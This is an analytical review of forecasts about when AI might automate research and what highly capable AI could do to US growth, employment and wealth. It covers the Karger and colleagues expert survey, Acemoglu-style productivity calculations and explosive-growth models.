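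The modal year often comes well before the median, because an event can happen decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. In the invented laundry robot example, the chance per year peaked in the early 2030s, although the median was 2042. A reader who mistakes the mode for the median will think the forecaster has become more sceptical when they later see the median. The AI Futures Project tried to correct such misunderstandings in a January 2026 post.

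The November update led to another mix-up. The opening summary of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report, says the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved five months earlier. Lifland's median actually moved by about three years. Five months is how far the acceleration at Anthropic was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, as the article later explains.

The forecasters are partly to blame, because in their subtitle they announce an intelligence explosion in 2027, but in the post they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will *probably* exist by then if nobody slows down. An explosion would also require each improvement to lead quickly to the next. In most simulations of their December 2025 model, this did not happen for research taste alone.

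### What AI companies say

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards it. A target like this differs from a forecast because it has no probability attached, and a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or impress investors. OpenAI can also decide what counts as an AI researcher. If a system made useful contributions to research but still needed human direction, OpenAI could reasonably claim to have met its target, even though the system would not meet the AI Futures Project's milestone.

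Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, did give a forecast. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, he put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, which implies a median in 2028. The event he forecast may be harder to achieve than a superhuman AI researcher, since a company whose AI outperforms its researchers could still keep people involved.

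| Statement | Type | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Target | March 2028 |
| Clark's AI that builds its successor alone | Forecast | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | Trend extrapolation | July or September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | Conditional forecast | Probably in 2027 |

An extrapolation gives the date on which a trend would reach a certain level if it continued, while a forecast also reflects the forecaster's judgment of whether it will continue. The AI Futures Project publishes both, so its extrapolations are easy to quote as if they were its forecasts.

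McCandlish was more cautious in November. He thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to tell by how much, and he gave no date. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though development could by default accelerate further. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. Overall progress had only doubled, even if the figure of 12 was accurate.

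### Company insiders and academics

Field and co-authors interviewed AI researchers in 2025 and found that those at universities were more sceptical than those at companies that automated research would lead to explosive progress.

The METR report gives some support to company researchers' forecasts, since the acceleration was clearest in models that nobody outside the companies had seen. But people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and many employees have a financial stake in their company's success. Academics have less to gain from a bold forecast, but they have to judge progress from public models that may be months out of date.

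This disagreement is relevant to the AI Futures Project's dates because the group takes insiders' views into account. In April 2026, company researchers the group respected were sticking to predictions even bolder than its own, and it counted this as modest evidence for earlier dates. That is sensible if those researchers have information that outsiders lack, but their predictions add very little evidence if they mainly reflect a shared outlook.

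### Benchmarks and real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the trends themselves are misleading. He compares the curves from METR and AI 2027 with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that real work is far messier than the tests and that AI completes much shorter tasks than the curves imply. He attributes the difference to benchmark design. Evaluators need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of what makes real research difficult.

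Forecasters can accept part of this without changing their dates much. If AI's time horizon on real tasks is a tenth of its horizon on tests but doubles just as fast, it will reach any given length 3.3 doublings later. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about 13 months.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. According to his analysis, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If the horizon on real tasks doubled every eight months instead of every four, the earlier table's date for a one-year horizon would move from May 2029 to July 2032, and the lower starting point would delay it further.

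One reply is that the AI Futures Project now relies less on time horizons. Since August its preferred anchor has been coding uplift, which concerns real work, and its November dates are based mainly on the METR report. But its uplift figures come partly from employees' own estimates, and METR's index has the same bias towards tasks that are easy to check.

Another reply is that Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, so both sides could be right about the companies they studied. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI could rule out this effect by giving each new model the same set of old internal tasks and publishing the results.

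## The 2025–26 survey of economists and AI experts on the US economy

The AI Futures Project's dates leave open what such systems would do to growth and employment. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put this question to economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They asked for forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The median economist forecast 2.5% annual growth for the late 2040s, rising to only 3.5% if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

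### Who took part

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The team also offered prizes for the best written explanations.

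The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. The team later excluded 26 of the 147 because they didn't meet its criteria. Superforecasters took part at a much higher rate, 38 out of 54, but the team already knew them from earlier projects.

The team looked for economists in three categories and recruited 24 who study AI, 43 who study growth and technology, and 2 in a category for famous economists such as Nobel prize winners. In its summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute calls the 69 "leading economists". That description is generous, since only about 37% had published in one of the discipline's top five journals. Only 35% were from North America, although all the questions were about the US.

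The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues therefore give more weight to the answers of experienced and non-European economists. This lowers the growth forecasts somewhat and moves the long-term forecasts of labour force participation further from today's level. As with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as prior interest in AI. The other groups' answers are unweighted, so their results describe only the people who replied.

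### The three scenarios

The scenarios resemble those in the panel's first survey and cover research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can review scientific literature as well as a good PhD student and top up an online grocery order.
- In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
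- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, replace any paralegal or customer service agent, and write a prize-worthy book and then negotiate the contract for it.

An ability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability. The instructions also stated that the scenarios describe capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay adoption.

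On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. As in the earlier panel survey, respondents were forecasting which scenario a group of experts will choose as the best match. Bouchard's objection to that survey also applies here, since respondents had no option below "slow".

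Economists' forecasts varied widely around the averages. A quarter of economists put the probability of the rapid scenario at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. They disagreed even more about the slow scenario, which a quarter put at 16.8% or less and another quarter at 60% or more.

### The forecasts

The table shows each group's median forecasts, first overall and then for the rapid scenario. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, and the wealth share is the share of national wealth that the richest 10% of households own.

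| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–49 | 2.5% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 2.8% / 4.5% |
| Productivity growth per year, 2030 | 1.2% / 2.0% | 1.2% / 1.9% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Productivity growth per year, 2050 | 1.5% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 1.3% / 2.5% |
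| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% / 59.1% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.6% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% / 55.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 73.2% / 75.0% | 72.9% / 75.0% | 72.1% / 74.4% | 72.0% / 75.0% |
| Wealth share, 2050 | 75.0% / 80.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% | 74.5% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

(The paper also gives the economists' participation forecast for 2030 under the rapid scenario as 59.3%. Its abstract quotes growth of "around 4%" by 2050 in that scenario, which is the median for economists and AI experts together.)

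For comparison, US growth averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025, and productivity grew by about 1% a year. The participation rate was 62.6% in January 2025, and the wealth share was 71.2% in 2023.

The overall growth forecasts look similar to recent growth, but they are higher than most official and commercial forecasts. Of nine such forecasts for 2025–29, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's was above the economists' 2.5%. The two available for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%.

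One extra percentage point of growth also adds up over time. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 at the growth rates economists forecast for the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion it would produce at the rates they forecast overall. Still, the economists' median forecasts all have precedents. US growth averaged about 4% between 1951 and 1973, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the richest 10% last held 80% of the wealth in 1939.

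For growth, participation and some other quantities, respondents also gave a 10th and a 90th percentile, meaning values they thought had a 10% chance of being too high and a 10% chance of being too low. These are the group medians for growth:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall | 1.0–4.0% | 1.2–4.4% | 1.0–4.0% | 1.0–3.9% |
| 2025–29, rapid scenario | 1.2–5.5% | 2.2–6.5% | 2.0–6.0% | 2.0–6.0% |
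| 2045–49, overall | 0.4–5.0% | 1.2–5.3% | 1.0–5.0% | 1.0–5.0% |
| 2045–49, rapid scenario | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

Like the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's range of AGI dates, these ranges leave out people with unusual opinions. Under the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a *central* forecast of 10% or more for growth in the late 2040s, and a quarter of the economists gave 4.5% or more.

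In the rapid scenario, economists expected labour's share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050, but they also expected the median household's real income to reach $100,000, compared with $93,175 in their overall forecast. They expected unemployment to be only 6%, which is compatible with a large fall in participation because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed.

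In the rapid scenario, economists expected manual work to shrink more than office work. They forecast that skilled trades and industrial jobs would fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs would stay at about 20%. The scenario includes robots that can work in any factory, which may explain the larger drop in manual work even though AI has so far mostly been used for writing and programming.

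### How much of the fall in participation is due to AI

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation under the rapid scenario to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. The respondents didn't make this estimate themselves. The authors derived it by comparing the economists' forecasts for two scenarios:

- From 62% in February 2026, participation falls to 55.0% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, a drop of 7 percentage points.
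- In the slow scenario it falls to 59.2%, a drop of 2.8 points.
- The difference of 4.2 points is 60% of the total drop. Applied to about 270 million adults, it comes to 11 million people, which the authors round down to 10 million.

The calculation treats the slow scenario as if AI had no effect in it. "Lost jobs" is also imprecise, because some of the 10 million people might stop working by choice, for instance if AI made their families richer.

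Even the fall in the slow scenario is surprisingly large. The authors describe the small declines in the overall forecasts as consistent with demographic change, but the Congressional Budget Office, which accounts for ageing, projects a participation rate of about 62% for the late 2040s. The economists' forecast was almost three points lower, even with slow AI progress. They may have information that the budget office lacks, or they may have extended the downward trend in the chart that the survey showed them.

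### Why the rapid scenario barely changes the overall forecast

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their overall growth forecast is close to today's rate. This is partly simple arithmetic. Suppose growth will be 3.5% in a scenario with a 14% chance and 2.5% otherwise. The average is

0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.5% = 2.64%.

An extra point of growth in the rapid scenario therefore adds only 0.14 points to the overall forecast. The same sum with the economists' forecasts for 2025–29, which were 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid, gives

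0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%,

almost exactly their published 2.5%.

The forecast is modest mainly because economists expect modest growth even in the rapid scenario, and less because they give that scenario a low probability. An economist who was certain of the rapid scenario, and otherwise agreed with the median, would still forecast growth of only 3.5% for the late 2040s. If she instead expected 20% growth in that scenario, even a 14% chance of it would raise her average forecast to almost 5%.

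These sums treat the published figures as averages, but the figures are medians, which don't combine in this way. For example, an economist might be sure that growth will be 20% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% otherwise. If she gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance, her average forecast is almost 5%, but her median is 2.5% and would stay there even if she raised the 20% to 50%. The median across a group can hide extreme answers in the same way.

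The percentiles show that most of these economists did not see even a small chance of explosive growth, which the median forecast of 2.5% alone could not rule out. Assuming the rapid scenario, the median economist still gave only a 10% chance to growth above 7% in the late 2040s.

### The reasons respondents gave

Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that decades passed between the arrival of electricity, cars and personal computers and the resulting gains in productivity. Some also expected gains to be limited wherever human labour remained a bottleneck. (The team used a language model to identify the themes in these explanations and checked them by hand.)

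Another common reason was that other trends would offset the gains from AI. Economists mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or thought power stations and data centres would take too long to build. A few wrote about social unrest, war or human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before.

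Ageing and trade wars would hold back growth whether AI progress was slow or rapid, so they help to explain why the overall forecast is low, but not why moving from slow to rapid progress adds only 1.5 percentage points to growth in the late 2040s. The increase would be that small only if slow adoption or physical bottlenecks persisted for at least 15 years after machines could do most work at the same cost as humans. Electricity adoption was that slow, but capable AI might speed up its own deployment, as Sarma and colleagues noted.

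The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh any obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world. They wondered whether it would include economic activity in space and whether the US would still exist.

### Policies

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Economists were most likely to support retraining, with 71.8% in favour. The proposal would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years. Economists predicted that in the rapid scenario it would raise participation by 1 percentage point and growth by 0.2 points in 2030. They expected a federal job guarantee to increase participation the most, but only 13.7% supported one. More generous unemployment insurance had 62.3% support, although the median prediction was no change in growth or participation.

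The public was more willing than economists to support broad programmes. Among the public, 57.1% wanted the job guarantee and 47.9% wanted a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which 37.4% of economists supported. Economists predicted that the basic income, with the 15% sales tax needed to pay for it, would lower participation by 2 points. The two groups had similar forecasts for the economy, so their policy differences probably stem more from their values and their beliefs about what such programmes would do.

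Economists did not expect the government to adopt these policies by the end of 2026. They gave a basic income or a job guarantee less than a 1% chance of becoming law by then, and retraining a 10% chance.

### What the economists disagree about

Two economists may forecast different growth rates because one expects faster progress in AI, or because they disagree about how that progress would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues compared these two sources of disagreement using a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of forecasts around their average into parts with different causes.

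They first fitted a probability curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had no percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and worked out what each person must believe about the merged scenario. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the average for the merged scenario is

(overall average − *p* × rapid average) / (1 − *p*).

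An economist with an overall average of 2.5%, a rapid average of 3.5% and a *p* of 14% must expect about 2.3% if progress isn't rapid. A similar calculation gives the variance. Some answers were inconsistent because they implied a negative variance, which is impossible. The authors dropped 7% of the economists' answers on growth for 2030 and 16% for 2050 for this reason.

They then pooled all the curves and divided the total variance into four parts. Two of them come from individuals' own uncertainty, about which scenario will happen and about the outcome within each scenario. The other two come from disagreement between people. These are the results for economists:

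| | Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | Uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 4.9% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 5.0% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 3.5% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 80.1% | 5.6% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
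| Wealth share, 2050 | 79.0% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from individual respondents' uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement about growth in 2030 (16.1 out of 16.4) concerns AI's economic effects, and 2% concerns AI progress. The authors conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

The method doesn't produce this result automatically. In an invented example from the paper, one forecaster sees a 40% chance of rapid AI progress and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2.0% otherwise. Another sees a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for 3%.

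The 0.3% is so small because of how the authors define it. In their formulas, this part of the variance is equal to

(variance of people's probabilities for the rapid scenario) × (difference in average growth between the rapid scenario and the merged one)².

Economists' probabilities typically differed from the average of 14% by 8 or 9 points, and the difference in growth was about 1 percentage point. This part of the variance is therefore 0.085² × 1² ≈ 0.007, or 0.3% of the total of 2.23. With the same probabilities and a growth difference of 10 points, it would be 100 times as large. The share is low because most economists think that even rapid AI progress would add only about a point to growth, so their disagreement about progress makes little difference to their growth forecasts.

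### Cunningham's opposite view

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He concluded that the forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well its output can replace human work. The models' assumptions partly support this. The lowest estimate assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while one of the highest assumes that it will automate all tasks within 20 years.

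Karger and colleagues studied a different group of people than he did, so both could be right. Most of the surveyed economists gave growth forecasts within a percentage point or two of each other, even for the rapid scenario. Their differences could be mainly about economics, while the much larger gap between them and someone who forecasts 20% growth could be mainly about AI.

The survey does provide some direct evidence against Cunningham. When everyone had to assume the same rapid progress, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average chance also had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than the rest. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared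 with 10% in the original sample. Yet both samples forecast 2.5% growth for 2030, and the panel's forecast for 2050 was half a percentage point higher.

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers 2025–29. In the rapid scenario, AI might reach the level it describes only after that period, so the answers to this question are weak evidence of how such AI would affect growth.

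The later question has the opposite problem, because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI between 2030 and 2050. Suppose two economists agree on how any given AI system would affect growth, but one thinks progress will stop soon after 2030 and the other expects superintelligence by 2040. They will give different forecasts for the late 2040s under the same scenario, and the paper will count this as disagreement about AI's effects, although they disagree only about AI progress. Similarly, someone who expects the rapid scenario's machines in 2033 has to choose a slower scenario for 2030 but may still forecast very high growth for 2050. This narrows the difference between growth forecasts under the different scenarios, which makes beliefs about AI progress seem less important.

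Merging the slow and moderate scenarios distorts the results in a similar way. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another of moderate progress, the difference in their forecasts also counts as disagreement about effects. The distortion is probably small, since median growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 points for 2030. A rough calculation suggests the distortion accounts for about a tenth of the measured disagreement about effects.

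The pooled analysis also caps growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the variance. The cap has little effect on economists' forecasts, but it removes much of the difference between AI experts who expect 10% growth and those who expect 30%. It could bias the result in either direction, because it reduces the measured disagreement about effects within the rapid scenario but also lowers that scenario's average growth, which makes beliefs about AI progress matter less.

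Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have imagined different machines, because each scenario combines mental and physical abilities. The written explanations suggest that this happened in a fairly consistent way. Those who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They add that the charts of past data may have kept everyone's forecasts close to historical rates, whatever people believed about AI.

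The survey is good evidence that most economists would not forecast explosive growth even if they were convinced that the rapid scenario would happen by 2030. It can't show how much of their disagreement about 2050 is about AI between 2030 and 2050. A follow-up could remove differences in timing by asking about growth five and ten years after machines reach a stated level, whenever that happens. It could also ask half of the respondents to assume that AI stops improving at that point. If their forecasts were much closer together than the other half's, that would support Cunningham's view.

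## Calculations of AI's effect on growth and productivity

The economists in that survey used their own judgement to forecast growth. Other economists calculate AI's effect from assumptions about how many tasks it changes, how much it cuts their cost and how quickly firms adopt it. Their results range from about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to more than 15. Most of these calculations don't include an arrival date for AGI. The low ones assume that AI stays roughly as it was in 2023 and spreads through the economy over ten years. The highest assume that AI can already replace people almost everywhere.

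The low estimates cover only AI's contribution to growth. In *AI Meets Trade*, a study for the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) warn against simply adding such a figure to an existing growth forecast, because most forecasts already assume some technological progress.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break it down into four inputs:

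- Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of GDP. This figure is based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged how much of each work task a language model could do or speed up.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. The figure comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task, the average result of two studies, one on customer service and one on professional writing.
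- Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

The gain in total factor productivity is the product of the four:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007.

That is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

To see why the inputs multiply, suppose a letter to a customer costs a firm $10, of which $5.70 pays the clerk and the rest pays for the computer and the office. If AI cuts the labour cost by 27%, the letter costs $1.54 less, a saving of about 15%. Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy that gets this saving, 4.6%. AI therefore saves about 15% of $4.60 in every $100 the economy spends, or about $0.70, so the economy can produce the same output with 0.7% fewer resources.

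This is a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving raises total productivity by the saving times the share of GDP it applies to. Firms may also use more of the tasks that have become cheaper, but this adds little. If they bought 10% more of them, or another $0.46 worth, the extra gain would be at most 15% of that, about seven cents. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which prices reflect costs, and it holds only for small changes.

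The formula also covers only savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but immediately sets aside the most important channels. The objection is a good reason not to treat Acemoglu's 0.07 as AI's total effect, but it doesn't undermine his estimate for the channel he includes.

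### Changing the inputs one at a time

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get a result almost ten times as high:

| Change | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | Labour share | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.07 |
| More tasks exposed | 60% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.21 |
| More of them profitable | 60% | 50% | 27% | 57% | 0.46 |
| Larger saving per task | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 |

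The change in exposure matters most. The 60% figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require rather than at individual tasks. This broad measure probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only a little. Aghion and Bunel nevertheless apply a 40% saving to all of it, based on studies of customer service, writing and programming, where AI is unusually helpful. Combining the two figures may well overstate AI's effect on productivity.

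Their case for the second change is stronger. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% is based on current costs, but computing is getting cheaper. If its cost falls by 22% a year, as it has recently, about half of the tasks will be profitable to automate within ten years, and if it falls by 50% a year, about 80% will. The third change comes mainly from including the programming study, which found a 56% gain. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested a very narrow task. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points when they use the lowest and highest plausible values for every input.

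Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect from past technology booms. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the US computer boom after 1995. An AI boom of similar size would add 0.8–1.3 points to annual productivity growth. But this estimate assumes that AI will match two of the most successful technologies in history, and growth soon fell back to its earlier rate or below after both booms.

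*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also follows Acemoglu's method. It uses the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues but finds that 40% of GDP is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure. The ratings sort tasks into five categories. In the middle category, AI can do 50–90% of the work, and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a score of 0.5 for convenience. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly 50% of the work, and so left the whole category out. Correcting only this input would raise Acemoglu's result from 0.07 to about 0.14 percentage points a year.

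Arnon also projects the timing of AI's effect, based on how computers, the internet and cloud computing spread. AI would add 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The contribution would peak at about 0.2 points in 2032 and then fade, because firms would have fewer profitable uses left to adopt. Productivity would be 1.5% higher by 2035 than without AI, an average gain of 0.15 points a year, and 3.7% higher by 2075.

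### The OECD's calculation

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) does the calculation for each sector of the US economy, multiplying the gain per task, the share of tasks exposed and the share of firms that adopt AI, and then combines the results. In a presentation of the paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive and that 23% of firms adopt it in the slow scenario. The 23% figure happens to equal Acemoglu's share of profitable tasks.

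The OECD's calculation applies the 30% saving to capital as well as labour, since a clerk who finishes a letter sooner also frees up the computer and the office. Replacing Acemoglu's 27% × 57% with 30% doubles his result to 0.14 points a year, still below the OECD's 0.25 for slow adoption. The rest of the difference must come from how the OECD measures exposure and from savings that one sector passes on to others, as when cheaper accounting lowers a builder's costs.

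In the fast scenario, 40% of firms adopt AI, which alone would raise the gain from 0.25 to about 0.43 points. The scenario also assumes more capable AI that works with other software, which brings the gain to about 0.6 points.

### The estimates in one unit

Some of these figures are for total factor productivity and others are for labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. When total factor productivity rises, firms usually invest more in equipment, which raises labour productivity further. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column on the OECD estimates, accounts for this by multiplying the gain in total factor productivity by 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity. If people work as much as before, GDP grows by the same extra amount.

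The table includes an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs from 2023, which Cunningham (2025) summarises in *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended*.

| Calculation | Published gain | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity up 0.7% in ten years | 0.1 |
| Arnon | Total factor productivity up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.2 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024) | Total factor productivity growth up 0.25–0.6 points | 0.4–0.9 |
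| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | Total factor productivity growth up 0.68 points | 1.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | Labour productivity growth up 0.8–1.3 points | 0.8–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity growth up just under 1.5 points | 1.5 |

(Arnon expects GDP to rise by the same 1.5% as total factor productivity, without extra investment. On that basis the figure would be 0.15.)

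Even the middle of this range would be a big improvement for many countries. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023.

But the figures are averages over about a decade, and the boost doesn't last. Aghion and Bunel expect it to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Arnon estimates a permanent effect of less than 0.04 points a year. These estimates therefore shouldn't be extended to the late 2040s, the period covered by the surveyed economists' long-term forecast.

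### Models that allow explosive growth

The second group of models assumes AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Karger and colleagues summarise three of them. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review theoretical models in which growth keeps accelerating if AI automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly substitute for human labour is developed. Korinek (2024) models an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Productivity in OECD countries normally grows by 1–1.5% a year, so AI would account for about 17 percentage points of Korinek's figure, well over a hundred times Acemoglu's estimate.

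Ordinary growth models rule out such rates because machines need workers to run them. A bakery that buys a tenth oven for its only baker gets very little extra bread. Investment alone therefore has diminishing returns, and long-run growth depends on better technology and more people.

If machines can also do the baker's job and build more machines, this limit disappears. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $60 of output a year without human workers. Owners invest half of the output in new machines, and $10 worth of old ones wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $20, or 20%, and can grow by 20% again the next year because the new machines don't need workers either.

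So far, growth is fast but steady. If technology also improves by 2% a year, the same $100 worth of machines produces about $73 after ten years. Half of that, minus the $10 of wear, is almost $27, so the stock now grows by nearly 27% a year. Economists call this accelerating growth double-exponential.

The last step is to assume that machines do the research. Technology then improves at an increasing rate instead of a steady 2%, because every increase in output pays for more machine researchers, which improve technology faster. This is the feedback loop in the AI Futures Project's model, extended from AI companies to the whole economy. In some versions growth is hyperbolic, meaning output would become infinite on a particular date. Infinite output is impossible, so at least one assumption must fail before then, and the model can't show how fast the economy would be growing at that point.

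None of this gives a date for explosive growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% applies only if the necessary AI arrives.

### The bottleneck objection

The main objection is that progress in some tasks can't make up for a lack of progress in others. Economists associate this idea with William Baumol, who noticed that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of the economy. Filippucci and colleagues quote a paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who wrote that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

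According to Filippucci and colleagues, total factor productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, but the sector's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Computers became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their money on them, even though they bought far more computing power. Each further improvement in the sector's productivity therefore added less to total growth.

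An extreme case shows how much a bottleneck could matter. Suppose every product requires 100 tasks in fixed proportions, each of which takes the same amount of labour. AI makes some of the tasks free, and everyone who did them moves to the rest. If AI takes over half of the tasks, twice as many people work on each remaining one, so output can double. In general, if AI automates a share *s* of the tasks, output can rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*):

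| Tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Average growth if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% a year |
| 90% | 10 | 12% a year |
| 99% | 100 | 26% a year |

Output can't rise above this ceiling, however cheap the automated tasks become. If workers can't change jobs, output doesn't rise at all, because the same number of people still do the remaining tasks. This is an extreme version of a result in the OECD model, where the loss from bottlenecks is larger when labour and capital can't move between sectors.

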